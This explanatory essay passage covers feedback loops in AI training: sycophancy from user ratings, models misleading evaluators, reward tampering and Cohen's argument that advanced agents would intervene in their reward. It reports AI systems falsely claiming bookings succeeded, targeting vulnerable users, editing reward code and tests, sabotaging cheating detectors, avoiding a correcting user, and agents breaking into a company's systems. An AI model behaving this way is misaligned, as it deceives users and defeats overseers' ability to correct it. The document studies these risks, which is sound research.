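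FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43.

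A test this small can't reliably rank models that are close to perfect. Suppose one model fails 2 per cent of problems of this kind and another fails 0.5 per cent. The two would tie with all 43 right about a third of the time, although the first fails four times as often overall.

These ceilings don't form a loop on their own, because a model's success doesn't alter the problems, and the same test still separates weaker models as well as before. A loop could form if developers used a saturated test to choose between training methods, since they would be choosing largely by chance. But if that made their models noticeably worse, scores would fall below the ceiling and the test would become informative again, so the loop would limit itself.

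If test writers replace the problems with ones that current models fail, the test can again distinguish between models, but it is less independent of them because their failures helped determine which problems were included. The test will tend to understate those models' ability compared with that of a model with different weaknesses.

Entropy collapse is a feedback loop in a stronger sense than benchmark saturation, since each update to the policy depends on answers the policy itself produced. New problems immediately make a saturated benchmark able to distinguish between models again, but they may help a collapsed policy much less, because it has to produce different answers before it can learn which are better.

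## What does optimisation do to the people who judge it?

The repairs described so far often depend on people, such as raters who label a policy's latest answers, doctors who decide whether to act on a warning, and experts who write harder tests. But human judgement is also a signal, and the system being judged can damage it. The system can persuade people to approve of bad answers. It can also take over a task for so long that people get worse at doing it unaided, or answer their questions so conveniently that they stop posting the public questions and answers that later models would have learned from.

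Each of these is harmful in itself. They form a self-reinforcing loop only if the weakened judgement feeds back into training and makes the next system worse, and there is much less evidence for that step.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

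OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

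Before the release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up ratings, so the trial partly repeated the training signal and was poorly suited to revealing a fault in it. Automated tests also looked good, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

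In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *RLHS* (2025) tests the related idea of collecting ratings after people have seen simulated consequences of a model's advice. In its study of shopping advice, a model trained on immediate ratings still scored slightly higher on immediate satisfaction, which is roughly what a thumbs-up button records.

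The GPT-4o case shows part of a loop. Users' ratings helped to change the model, and users' approval then helped to get it released. But OpenAI's account gives no evidence that ratings of the sycophantic version were used to train a successor, or that anyone's judgement got worse. If people had always rated agreeable answers a little too generously, training optimised too hard for a signal that had not changed.

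### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced a more extreme version of this failure in simulation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model supplied the users' ratings, and training favoured the kinds of answer that had earned high ratings.

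In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, it advised people who were considering something harmful, such as taking up smoking. Williams and colleagues had set up the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The second case comes closer to changing the judge, because the advice affected what users did and therefore their later ratings.

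Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already been through safety training. It also appeared when only 2 per cent of the users in therapy-style conversations rewarded it. The model learned to recognise these vulnerable users from the background information it received, and it treated the others appropriately. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

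Two safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began discouraging people from booking. The results also suggest that such training can make a model's written reasoning less informative to people who monitor it.

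The experiment used only simulated users, which were fixed models that could not become easier to fool, so it covers only the policy's side of the loop. Later work has provided evidence on some of what Williams and colleagues had to assume about people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality than other answers, in hypothetical cases and in live conversations, and trusted the sycophantic model more.

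*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on real users' reactions. Developers built a reward model to predict when users would mark a message with "Love", gave it three different weights in training (including zero), and tested each resulting model on at least a million real prompts. Higher weights led to more Love reactions. The most heavily optimised model also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often react warmly to a goodbye. This is a real case of a policy exploiting user feedback, though far milder than the simulated cases.

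### Did RLHF teach models to mislead evaluators?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would lead a model to mislead paid evaluators. These evaluators might seem harder to exploit than users because they have instructions and no personal stake in the answer, and the model usually knows nothing about them.

The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the story and the model's argument. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether the code was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

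| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests as reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more accurate. With only two options per story question, an error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than guessing. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the model before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try.

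Researchers often cited this as evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on that reading in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the training program had cut each story to about a tenth of the average story length. They estimate that this made 86 to 88 per cent of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

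Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they removed the story text again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result is therefore fragile even without the story text.

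The critics did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three versions. In the programming task, the training code truncated about a third of the problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. That version also includes a reply from the original team, who argue that truncation is common in practice and that hiding the story from the reward model imitated human judges with too little time to check a long text.

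Such conditions may well occur, but the 2024 paper didn't mention them. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the study is still evidence that people struggle to judge a model that has learned to argue for its answers but not to get them right. Because of those conditions, it is weak evidence that RLHF usually produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and Carroll also co-led the experiments with simulated users.

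Even if the original findings held up completely, they would not show that the evaluators had lost any ability, because the same people judged both sets of answers and the second set was harder to judge. The degradation would reinforce itself only if their mistaken approvals were used to train the next reward model, and neither team did this.

### Does flattery make people worse judges?

A few studies suggest that sycophantic answers can change people as well as please them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites one in which sycophantic AI made people more confident in their own position and less willing to repair a relationship, and another in which it made it harder for people to correct misconceptions in a technical task. Someone who has kept a misconception is likely to give an unfair rating to the next answer that contradicts it. Ratings would then reflect the quality of answers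 less accurately, but the cited studies measured the effect on people, not how their later ratings affected a model.

Some users notice the flattery and discount it, which could slow the degradation. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), users reported a loss of trust in about 1.3 per cent of the discussions examined, because the AI praised every idea and they couldn't tell which ones were good. Other users welcomed the validation, and some described benefits to their mental health.

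Users who dislike flattery can restrain it only if they keep giving ratings. Suppose 60 of every 100 users approve of flattering answers and 40 disapprove. If half of those who disapprove stop using the product, approval rises from 60 to 75 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Training on those ratings would then push the model more strongly towards flattery. The same kind of loss occurs when non-native speakers abandon a speech recogniser, but I know of no study that has measured it for sycophancy.

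### Doctors who stop using the AI

A system can also weaken a person's judgement without convincing them of anything false. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

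*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors perform worse without AI after a period of using it. In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

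The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. The review lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and differences between the patients. The last is a particular worry because, once the software was available, the examinations without it may have involved a different kind of patient. If doctors find adenomas in 40 per cent of high-risk patients and 16.8 per cent of the others, a drop in the high-risk share from a half to about a quarter would produce the whole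 fall with no loss of skill. A shift that large should show up in patients' recorded characteristics, and adjustment can partly correct for it, but a smaller unrecorded shift could account for some of the fall. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, also advises caution in reading the result.

Other evidence is sparse and mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those with conventional training. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), a prospective Norwegian trial, describes the evidence on learning and loss of skill as scarce. AI could have both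 effects, since a beginner may learn from seeing growths marked on the screen, while an expert has less to learn and may search less carefully when the software is also searching.

None of this work tested whether the damage carries over into the training of new software, but it could if developers use ordinary hospital records. A pathologist can correct a false alarm by examining the tissue removed, but nobody examines a growth the doctor missed. If the Polish decline reflected lost skill, records of 1,000 unaided examinations would wrongly list about 60 more patients as having no adenoma, and a model trained on them would learn to treat some adenomas as normal tissue. Developers could avoid this by having several experts search the same recordings independently, provided those experts hadn't lost the same skill.

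### Did people stop asking one another for help?

Strangers check and correct one another's answers on public question-and-answer sites, which makes these sites a large-scale outside reference. Chatbots now answer many of the same questions in private. The clearest evidence of a decline comes from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared it with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites, where users were less likely to turn to ChatGPT instead. The paper estimated that ChatGPT's release had reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6 per cent, and a later version raised the estimate to 25 per cent. Votes on posts hardly changed, which suggests that average quality did not fall much.

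Such a comparison can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow. *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* (2025) points to tension among members over the site's partnership with OpenAI. That tension may have contributed to later losses, but the partnership dates from 2024, so it can't explain a fall in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

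Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found a different pattern on Reddit. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, they compared 26 communities that offer practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. After ChatGPT's release, posting in the advice communities rose by 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby communities, and the confidence interval excludes a relative fall of more than 3.4 per cent.

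They also ran the same analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect. Posting in communities for idle curiosity fell by a statistically significant 18.3 per cent after the release, but the earlier results showed that those communities had been shrinking at about that rate for years. Ibrahim and Zaki argue that similar trends could explain every published estimate, in either direction.

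Their own limit of 3.4 per cent may be slightly too strict for the same reason. At the earlier dates, the estimate for advice communities ranged from a fall of about 12 per cent to a rise of about 10 per cent. If ChatGPT's release coincided with the largest of those rises, its real effect would be a fall of about 4 per cent. That is about half the 8.3 per cent that an earlier study of Reddit reported, so a large early decline there looks unlikely.

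Totals could stay steady even as human writers left, if AI wrote the replacements. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that by 2024–25 the share of posts written by AI had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. That difference would have to be about 5.1 points for their data to be compatible with the earlier 8.3 per cent fall. They found no extra increase in AI-written comments, which matter more here because comments contain the answers. But this check is weaker, because their detectors often missed comments written by newer models.

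### Which questions disappear first

The content of posts matters more than their number for training a future model. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT to about 7 per cent three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in subjects on which the site already had plenty of material.

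These figures are shares of all questions, so the advanced share would rise from 15 to 54 per cent if the total fell by 72 per cent and the number of advanced questions stayed the same. Easy questions have therefore declined relative to hard ones, but the number of hard questions may not have risen. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a finding that the remaining questions are longer and more informative, and warns that the people who still post may become increasingly expert and unrepresentative.

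The thinner record can feed back into training. Han and colleagues note that developers trained earlier language models on text from Stack Overflow and its sister sites, and that the partnership with OpenAI was meant to bring the site's knowledge into OpenAI's GPT models. But none of these studies trained a model on the thinner record and found that it performed worse. Developers also have other sources of training data, including their own users' conversations, although a chatbot conversation may record a question without any independent answer.

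The pattern Han and colleagues describe could make the loop self-limiting. If the questions people stop posting are mainly ones that models already answer well, the losses fall on subjects with plenty of old material, and people still post questions about new subjects. Questions about OpenAI's programming interface, for example, grew from 0.008 to 0.150 per cent of the site's accumulated total. But this limit depends on people recognising when a chatbot has answered badly. Someone who accepts a convincing wrong answer has no reason to ask anyone else, so both the question and the correction would be missing from the public record.

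## Why would an optimiser tamper with its own reward?

In the loops described so far, systems mostly damaged their signals as a side effect. An optimiser can also raise its score by tampering with the process that produces it. A reward obtained this way has the same effect on training as one obtained by doing the task.

### Where an agent can interfere

A reward usually passes through several stages. Sensors or records supply information about the world, a reward function (often a computer program) turns this information into a number, and people may correct or retrain the function over time. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe interference at each stage:

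- **Reward-function tampering** changes the program or its output. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves inside the game. A capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score.
- **Input tampering** gives false information to a reward function that still works. A self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.
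- **Feedback tampering** interferes with the corrections or judgements that train the reward function. An agent that receives updates from its manufacturer might write its own update, which always awards the maximum.

Everitt and colleagues count feedback tampering as a form of reward-function tampering because both change the reward function. Separating them is useful here because feedback tampering also disables the usual means of repair.

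An older name for tampering is wireheading, after experiments on animals with electrodes in their brains. In a 1954 study, rats that could stimulate their own pleasure centres kept doing so and neglected food and sleep. Some researchers use the word only for interference with the reward function, while others use it for any interference with reward.

A person can also be part of the reward process. The false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' simulations resemble input tampering, with the user acting as the reward function. The alignment tampering that Hahm and colleagues describe is a weaker kind of influence, because the policy did not interfere with how anyone judged its answers.

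### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. The intended reward at each step is therefore

R* = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

The agent receives the implemented reward, which is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

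The numbers a and b are each +1 or −1, and two squares of the grid hold their current values. The agent can flip a value by stepping on its square. It can also visit a user on the grid, which sets both numbers correctly, to a = +1 and b = −1. At the start, however, a = −1 and b = +1, so the implemented reward mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds.

Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the agent has time to push all of them into the goal area. Once everything is in place, the rewards per step are:

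| What the agent does | a | b | Implemented reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then delivers the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, flips a and delivers everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises its total implemented reward will choose the last option if it has enough time. Avoiding the user already counts as tampering, because the designers assumed that the agent would not walk around the person who corrects it. Flipping a is tampering too. The amount of tampering is a poor measure of the harm, because the designers do worse in the second row than in the third, where the agent tampers more.

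Another version of the grid shows input tampering. The agent sees only four nearby squares through a camera, and the reward depends on how many diamonds the camera shows in the goal area. The agent can visit a special square to add fake diamonds to the picture, as if it had taped drawings to the lens. It gets the highest reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to the goal area, without moving the real diamond.

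In this version the agent shares a camera with the reward function, so falsifying the picture also hides the real world from the agent. That gives it some reason to keep the picture accurate, since it may need the information to act. If the agent has its own camera, it can falsify the reward function's picture and still see the world accurately.

To find out when tampering could benefit an agent, Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams with an arrow for each causal influence. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, an action can affect later rewards by moving objects, as the designers want, or by changing the numbers a and b. If no path runs from the agent's actions through a and b to its rewards, changing those numbers cannot help it. A path shows only that tampering might help. For example, an agent gains nothing by tampering with a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every situation.

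### Exploiting a score and altering it

Researchers often use "reward hacking" for any way of earning reward that the designers did not intend. The term covers two different problems. A language model might write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers, which exploits a flaw in the tests. It might instead change the tests so that they accept anything, which alters the signal. Everitt and colleagues reserve "tampering" for influence on the reward process itself. Most exploitation falls outside this definition, although input tampering counts as both exploitation and tampering.

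Exploiting a flawed test and altering a test require different safeguards. A careful reviewer could in principle find an exploitable flaw by examining the tests before training begins. The same review might find nothing wrong with tests that the model later changes, so preventing alteration also requires controlling what the model can access. Afterwards, an exploited test still provides an accurate record of what it measured, but an altered test may leave no trace of the original result.

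Whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designers meant to keep fixed. The squares that hold a and b are physically like any others in the grid, and are part of the reward function only because the designers treat them that way. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard description of an environment and its rewards isn't enough to determine whether an agent has tampered.

Social media is a difficult case for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis, which they attribute to Stuart Russell, that recommendation algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more "likes". If the service is supposed to offer useful content, this would be tampering by a system already in use. Jiang and colleagues' Optimal Oracle, which picks items for how much they will change the user, would count as tampering if the designers wanted to serve people's existing interests,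 but not if they only wanted clicks.

### Would an advanced agent intervene in its own reward?

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that an agent could build around itself to control every input to its reward function. The agent could then receive the highest reward whatever happened outside the box.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a more detailed argument about an idealised agent that must learn both how the world works and what its goal is. In an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment that removes the usual difficulty of measuring what people care about. A magic box accurately measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, and displays the result as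 a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

Everything the agent has experienced is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, as The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes. The reward will match the number on the paper, which rules out the first explanation, so the agent will then maximise the number the camera sees.

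The test favours the camera because the camera determines the reward. Improving the number on the box can't solve this, because the number must still reach the agent through some physical system. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that no observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the reward is itself the goal, because every reward the agent receives is consistent with it.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent can earn 0.6 at each step honestly, and the test takes one step and earns nothing. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can earn 1 instead of 0.6 at every later step. An agent that plans over 1,000 steps should run the test if it gives the camera explanation more than about a 0.15 per cent chance of being right. Over ten steps, the chance must exceed about 17 per cent, and over two steps the agent would lose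 reward by testing even if the explanation were certain to be right.

The full argument has six premises, all of which have met objections:

1. **The agent can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can.** These would include hypotheses about where its reward comes from. An agent might, however, perform well without representing reward at all. A chess program can collect a reward for every win by choosing good moves.
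2. **It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.** Training can hold an agent back from unfamiliar actions even when they look profitable. The divergence penalty in RLHF does this, but only up to a point. If the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty still prefers tampering when it raises the reward by more than about 14β, where β is the weight of the penalty.
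3. **It has no strong initial bias against the camera explanation.** An agent that has only ever seen chessboards probably would have one, because "win the game" is much simpler than an account of the computer that records the result. Cohen's answer is that economically useful agents will mostly deal with the physical world, and a good model of that world already includes cameras and computers.
4. **Testing the two explanations is cheap.** It isn't cheap for an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, as the example shows. An agent that no longer learns also gains nothing from a test.
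5. **If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.** The absence of a proof that something is impossible is weak evidence that it is possible. Designers might also supply such a proof in some cases, for example by physically isolating the agent and its human operator until a task ends.
6. **A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat people in a contest if winning is possible.** Skill isn't the only advantage that matters. People start with control of the buildings, the electricity and the hardware, and they may have other AI systems to help them.

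The first four premises explain why an agent would try to intervene, and the last two explain why it might succeed. Cohen and colleagues expect the consequences to be catastrophic. An agent that controls its reward still benefits from making interruption less likely. Even an increase from 99 to 99.9 per cent in its chance of keeping the reward is worthwhile if no other action would earn more. The objective doesn't specify when the reward is safe enough, and further protection could consume resources that people need.

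One can accept that agents will tamper and still reject this conclusion. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be about a 41 per cent chance that the first four were all true and about a 26 per cent chance that all six were. These numbers are only illustrative, and the premises are unlikely to be independent. An agent might also tamper for reasons that the argument doesn't cover.

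### Does training by reward produce an agent that pursues reward?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the assumption behind much of this argument. He argues that reward changes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. The robot may later learn that the button produces reward, but nothing it has learned so far gives it a reason to press the button.

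Such a robot might even have a reason to leave the button alone, if its behaviour is directed at tidy rooms and it can predict that pressing the button would change that behaviour and lead to fewer tidy rooms. Turner also points out that a system selected for producing a result does not necessarily pursue that result. Evolution favoured reproductive success, but people want many other things.

Turner made this argument in 2022 about methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a learned model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. An algorithm that predicts the reward from each possible plan and carries out the one with the highest prediction pursues reward by design.

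Cohen's reply concerns agents that must adapt quickly. Suppose an agent has only 50 attempts at each of many unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must work out what produces the score in each game and do more of it. Cohen argues that an agent good at this would treat reward as something to investigate and maximise, and that its deeper reasons for doing so hardly matter. This is persuasive for the games, but it is less clear that the agent would use the same strategy in familiar work, where it already knows what to do.

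Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. He originally thought that agents would acquire other goals long before they learned about reward. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

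This objection applies to tampering that an agent plans, and much less to tampering that it finds by accident. *DQN agent in toy control problem* describes a grid in which an agent earns reward for pushing one block into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees the first block go in. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera's view with one block and then pushing in several others. Even a very simple learner that keeps a table of past results and has no model of its world could learn to do this, although random exploration might take a long time to find it. Turner likewise accepts that a robot that presses its button early in training would become more likely to press it again, and recommends keeping the button out of its reach.

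### When tampering reinforces itself

Suppose that in each round, training multiplies the frequency of each action by its reward. Honest work earns 1 and tampering earns 3, as in the rocks-and-diamonds table, so the odds of tampering triple every round. If the agent starts by tampering once in 10,000 attempts, it will tamper about 40 per cent of the time after eight rounds and 86 per cent after ten.

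Group-relative training can react even more strongly to a rare success. If seven of eight answers leave the test alone and fail, while the eighth alters the test and earns a reward of 1, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The answer with the false reward therefore affects the policy most.

Tampering can increase without making the signal worse from round to round. If the designers restore the original reward function after every attempt, the next attempt starts with an accurate signal. The behaviour may still spread, but if the designers block access to the reward function, they can use that signal to train the system to stop tampering.

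The loop is more dangerous when the alteration persists, because the altered function also scores any action that would repair it. In the third row of the table, the agent receives 3 points per step. If it then visits the user, b returns to −1 and the agent's reward falls to −1 until it removes the rocks, after which it can earn only 1. Visiting the user was the route to the intended task before the tampering, but it now greatly reduces the agent's reward, so further training teaches the agent to avoid the user. This makes correction less likely, and new errors in the reward will also go uncorrected.

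Tampering can also end the learning process. If an agent sets its reward to the maximum for everything, honest work and tampering receive the same reward, so the signal can no longer reinforce one over the other. The loop is self-limiting because the behaviour stops getting worse, but it also stops improving, and an agent that has already learned to tamper will continue to do so.

An outside reference can reveal the problem. In the grid, someone could count the objects in the goal area instead of relying on the reported reward. Other designs are meant to remove the agent's incentive to tamper, for example by judging its future plans with its present reward function. An agent that has to learn from a reward that may already be corrupt faces a harder problem, since the reward alone may not show which experiences to trust.

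### What language models have done

In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models would tamper with their reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating, from flattery to altering a checklist of its own work. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. The model had never trained on this task, but it occasionally edited the code, in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. In some cases it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit.

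The experiment showed that a model could go from exploiting a score to altering one without being trained to alter it. It is also evidence that this was rare, even though the researchers had rewarded milder cheating and left the code accessible. Turner sees this rarity as support for his position. However, the low rate applies to a model that had not yet been rewarded for tampering. Continued training on the altered reward could have made tampering much more common, as in the example where the odds triple. The model is also several generations old.

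In November 2025, Anthropic published a study that used programming tasks from the training of its real models. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on such tasks, then trained it on tasks they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat. It also began to behave badly in unrelated tests, and sometimes sabotaged code intended to detect cheating.

Most of the cheating exploited weak tests, so the study is better evidence about exploitation than about tampering with a reward function. The sabotage is more relevant to a self-reinforcing loop, because a model that weakens the tools for detecting cheating could make its later cheating harder to correct. But the study tested for sabotage separately and did not feed the damaged tools back into training. The model also learned about cheating from the researchers' documents, though a model trained on large amounts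 of web text might well have found similar descriptions in that text.

The researchers also tested a possible remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other situations. The same rewarded action therefore had different effects depending on how the instructions described it. This fits Turner's view that a reward's effect depends on which computations it strengthens, but it doesn't rule out that some models pursue reward.

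An incident outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and judged in August that they seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers.

This is relevant to the first premise of Cohen and colleagues' argument, because the agents appear to have investigated where their score came from instead of only attempting the task. But an agent that finds out how a scorer works won't necessarily tamper with it. It could also use the information to do the task as intended or to exploit a weakness. Unlike a reward in training, a score in an evaluation can change a model's later behaviour only if developers train on the results or use them to choose between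 models. METR's judgement concerns the agents' motives during the incident, not the effects of any later training.

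## Should an optimiser take account of its effect on its signal?

Researchers give opposite answers to this question. In Gauthier and colleagues' account of iterated RLHF, a policy goes wrong because its training ignores how its answers will change the next reward model. Most work on tampering recommends ignoring such effects, because an agent that plans around its influence on its reward has a motive to use that influence. Either answer can be right, depending on what the optimiser can influence.

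### Judging plans by today's reward

An ordinary agent scores each future step with whatever reward function will be in place at that step, so it can gain by installing one that gives higher rewards. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, encountered this problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite any of their own code. In his solution, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation, the agent predicts the results of each plan and scores them all with its current reward function.

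In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an ordinary agent would flip the diamond's value and deliver the diamond and both rocks for 3 points per step. Under the present reward function, which gives −1 for a diamond and +1 for a rock, the same deliveries are worth only 1 point, while delivering the rocks alone is worth 2. An agent that judges outcomes by the present reward function therefore has no reason to flip the value.

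The agent may still have a reason to avoid the user, who would correct its reward function. After a correction it would deliver only the diamond, which the present function scores at −1. Everitt and colleagues describe two kinds of agent that plan for this differently. A preserving agent predicts how a new reward function would change its later actions, so it avoids the user and delivers rocks. An indifferent agent plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions, even though this is false. Meeting the user doesn't change its predicted score, so it has no reason to avoid them. In the grid it passes the user, receives the correction and delivers the diamond.

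An agent that is indifferent to correction has no reason to resist it, but also no reason to seek it. If the user stood far from the route to the rocks, the indifferent agent would probably never meet them and would go on delivering rocks. It also has no reason to protect a correct reward function from accidents, whereas a preserving agent does.

The guarantee for indifferent agents rests on two assumptions. The reward function must score the state of the world, not its own future settings, and must have no direct effect on the world. The second assumption fails if people can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then gain by changing it to look more cooperative. Training may also be harder to set up, since the agent has to optimise for a future in which its reward function never changes.

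### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Another way to remove the motive is to train an agent only on the reward for its next action. It then gains nothing by preparing to corrupt later rewards, but it also gains nothing by preparing to do useful work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer should supply the missing foresight. For each action a in situation s, training maximises

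r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It does keep an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making an action look more promising than it is.

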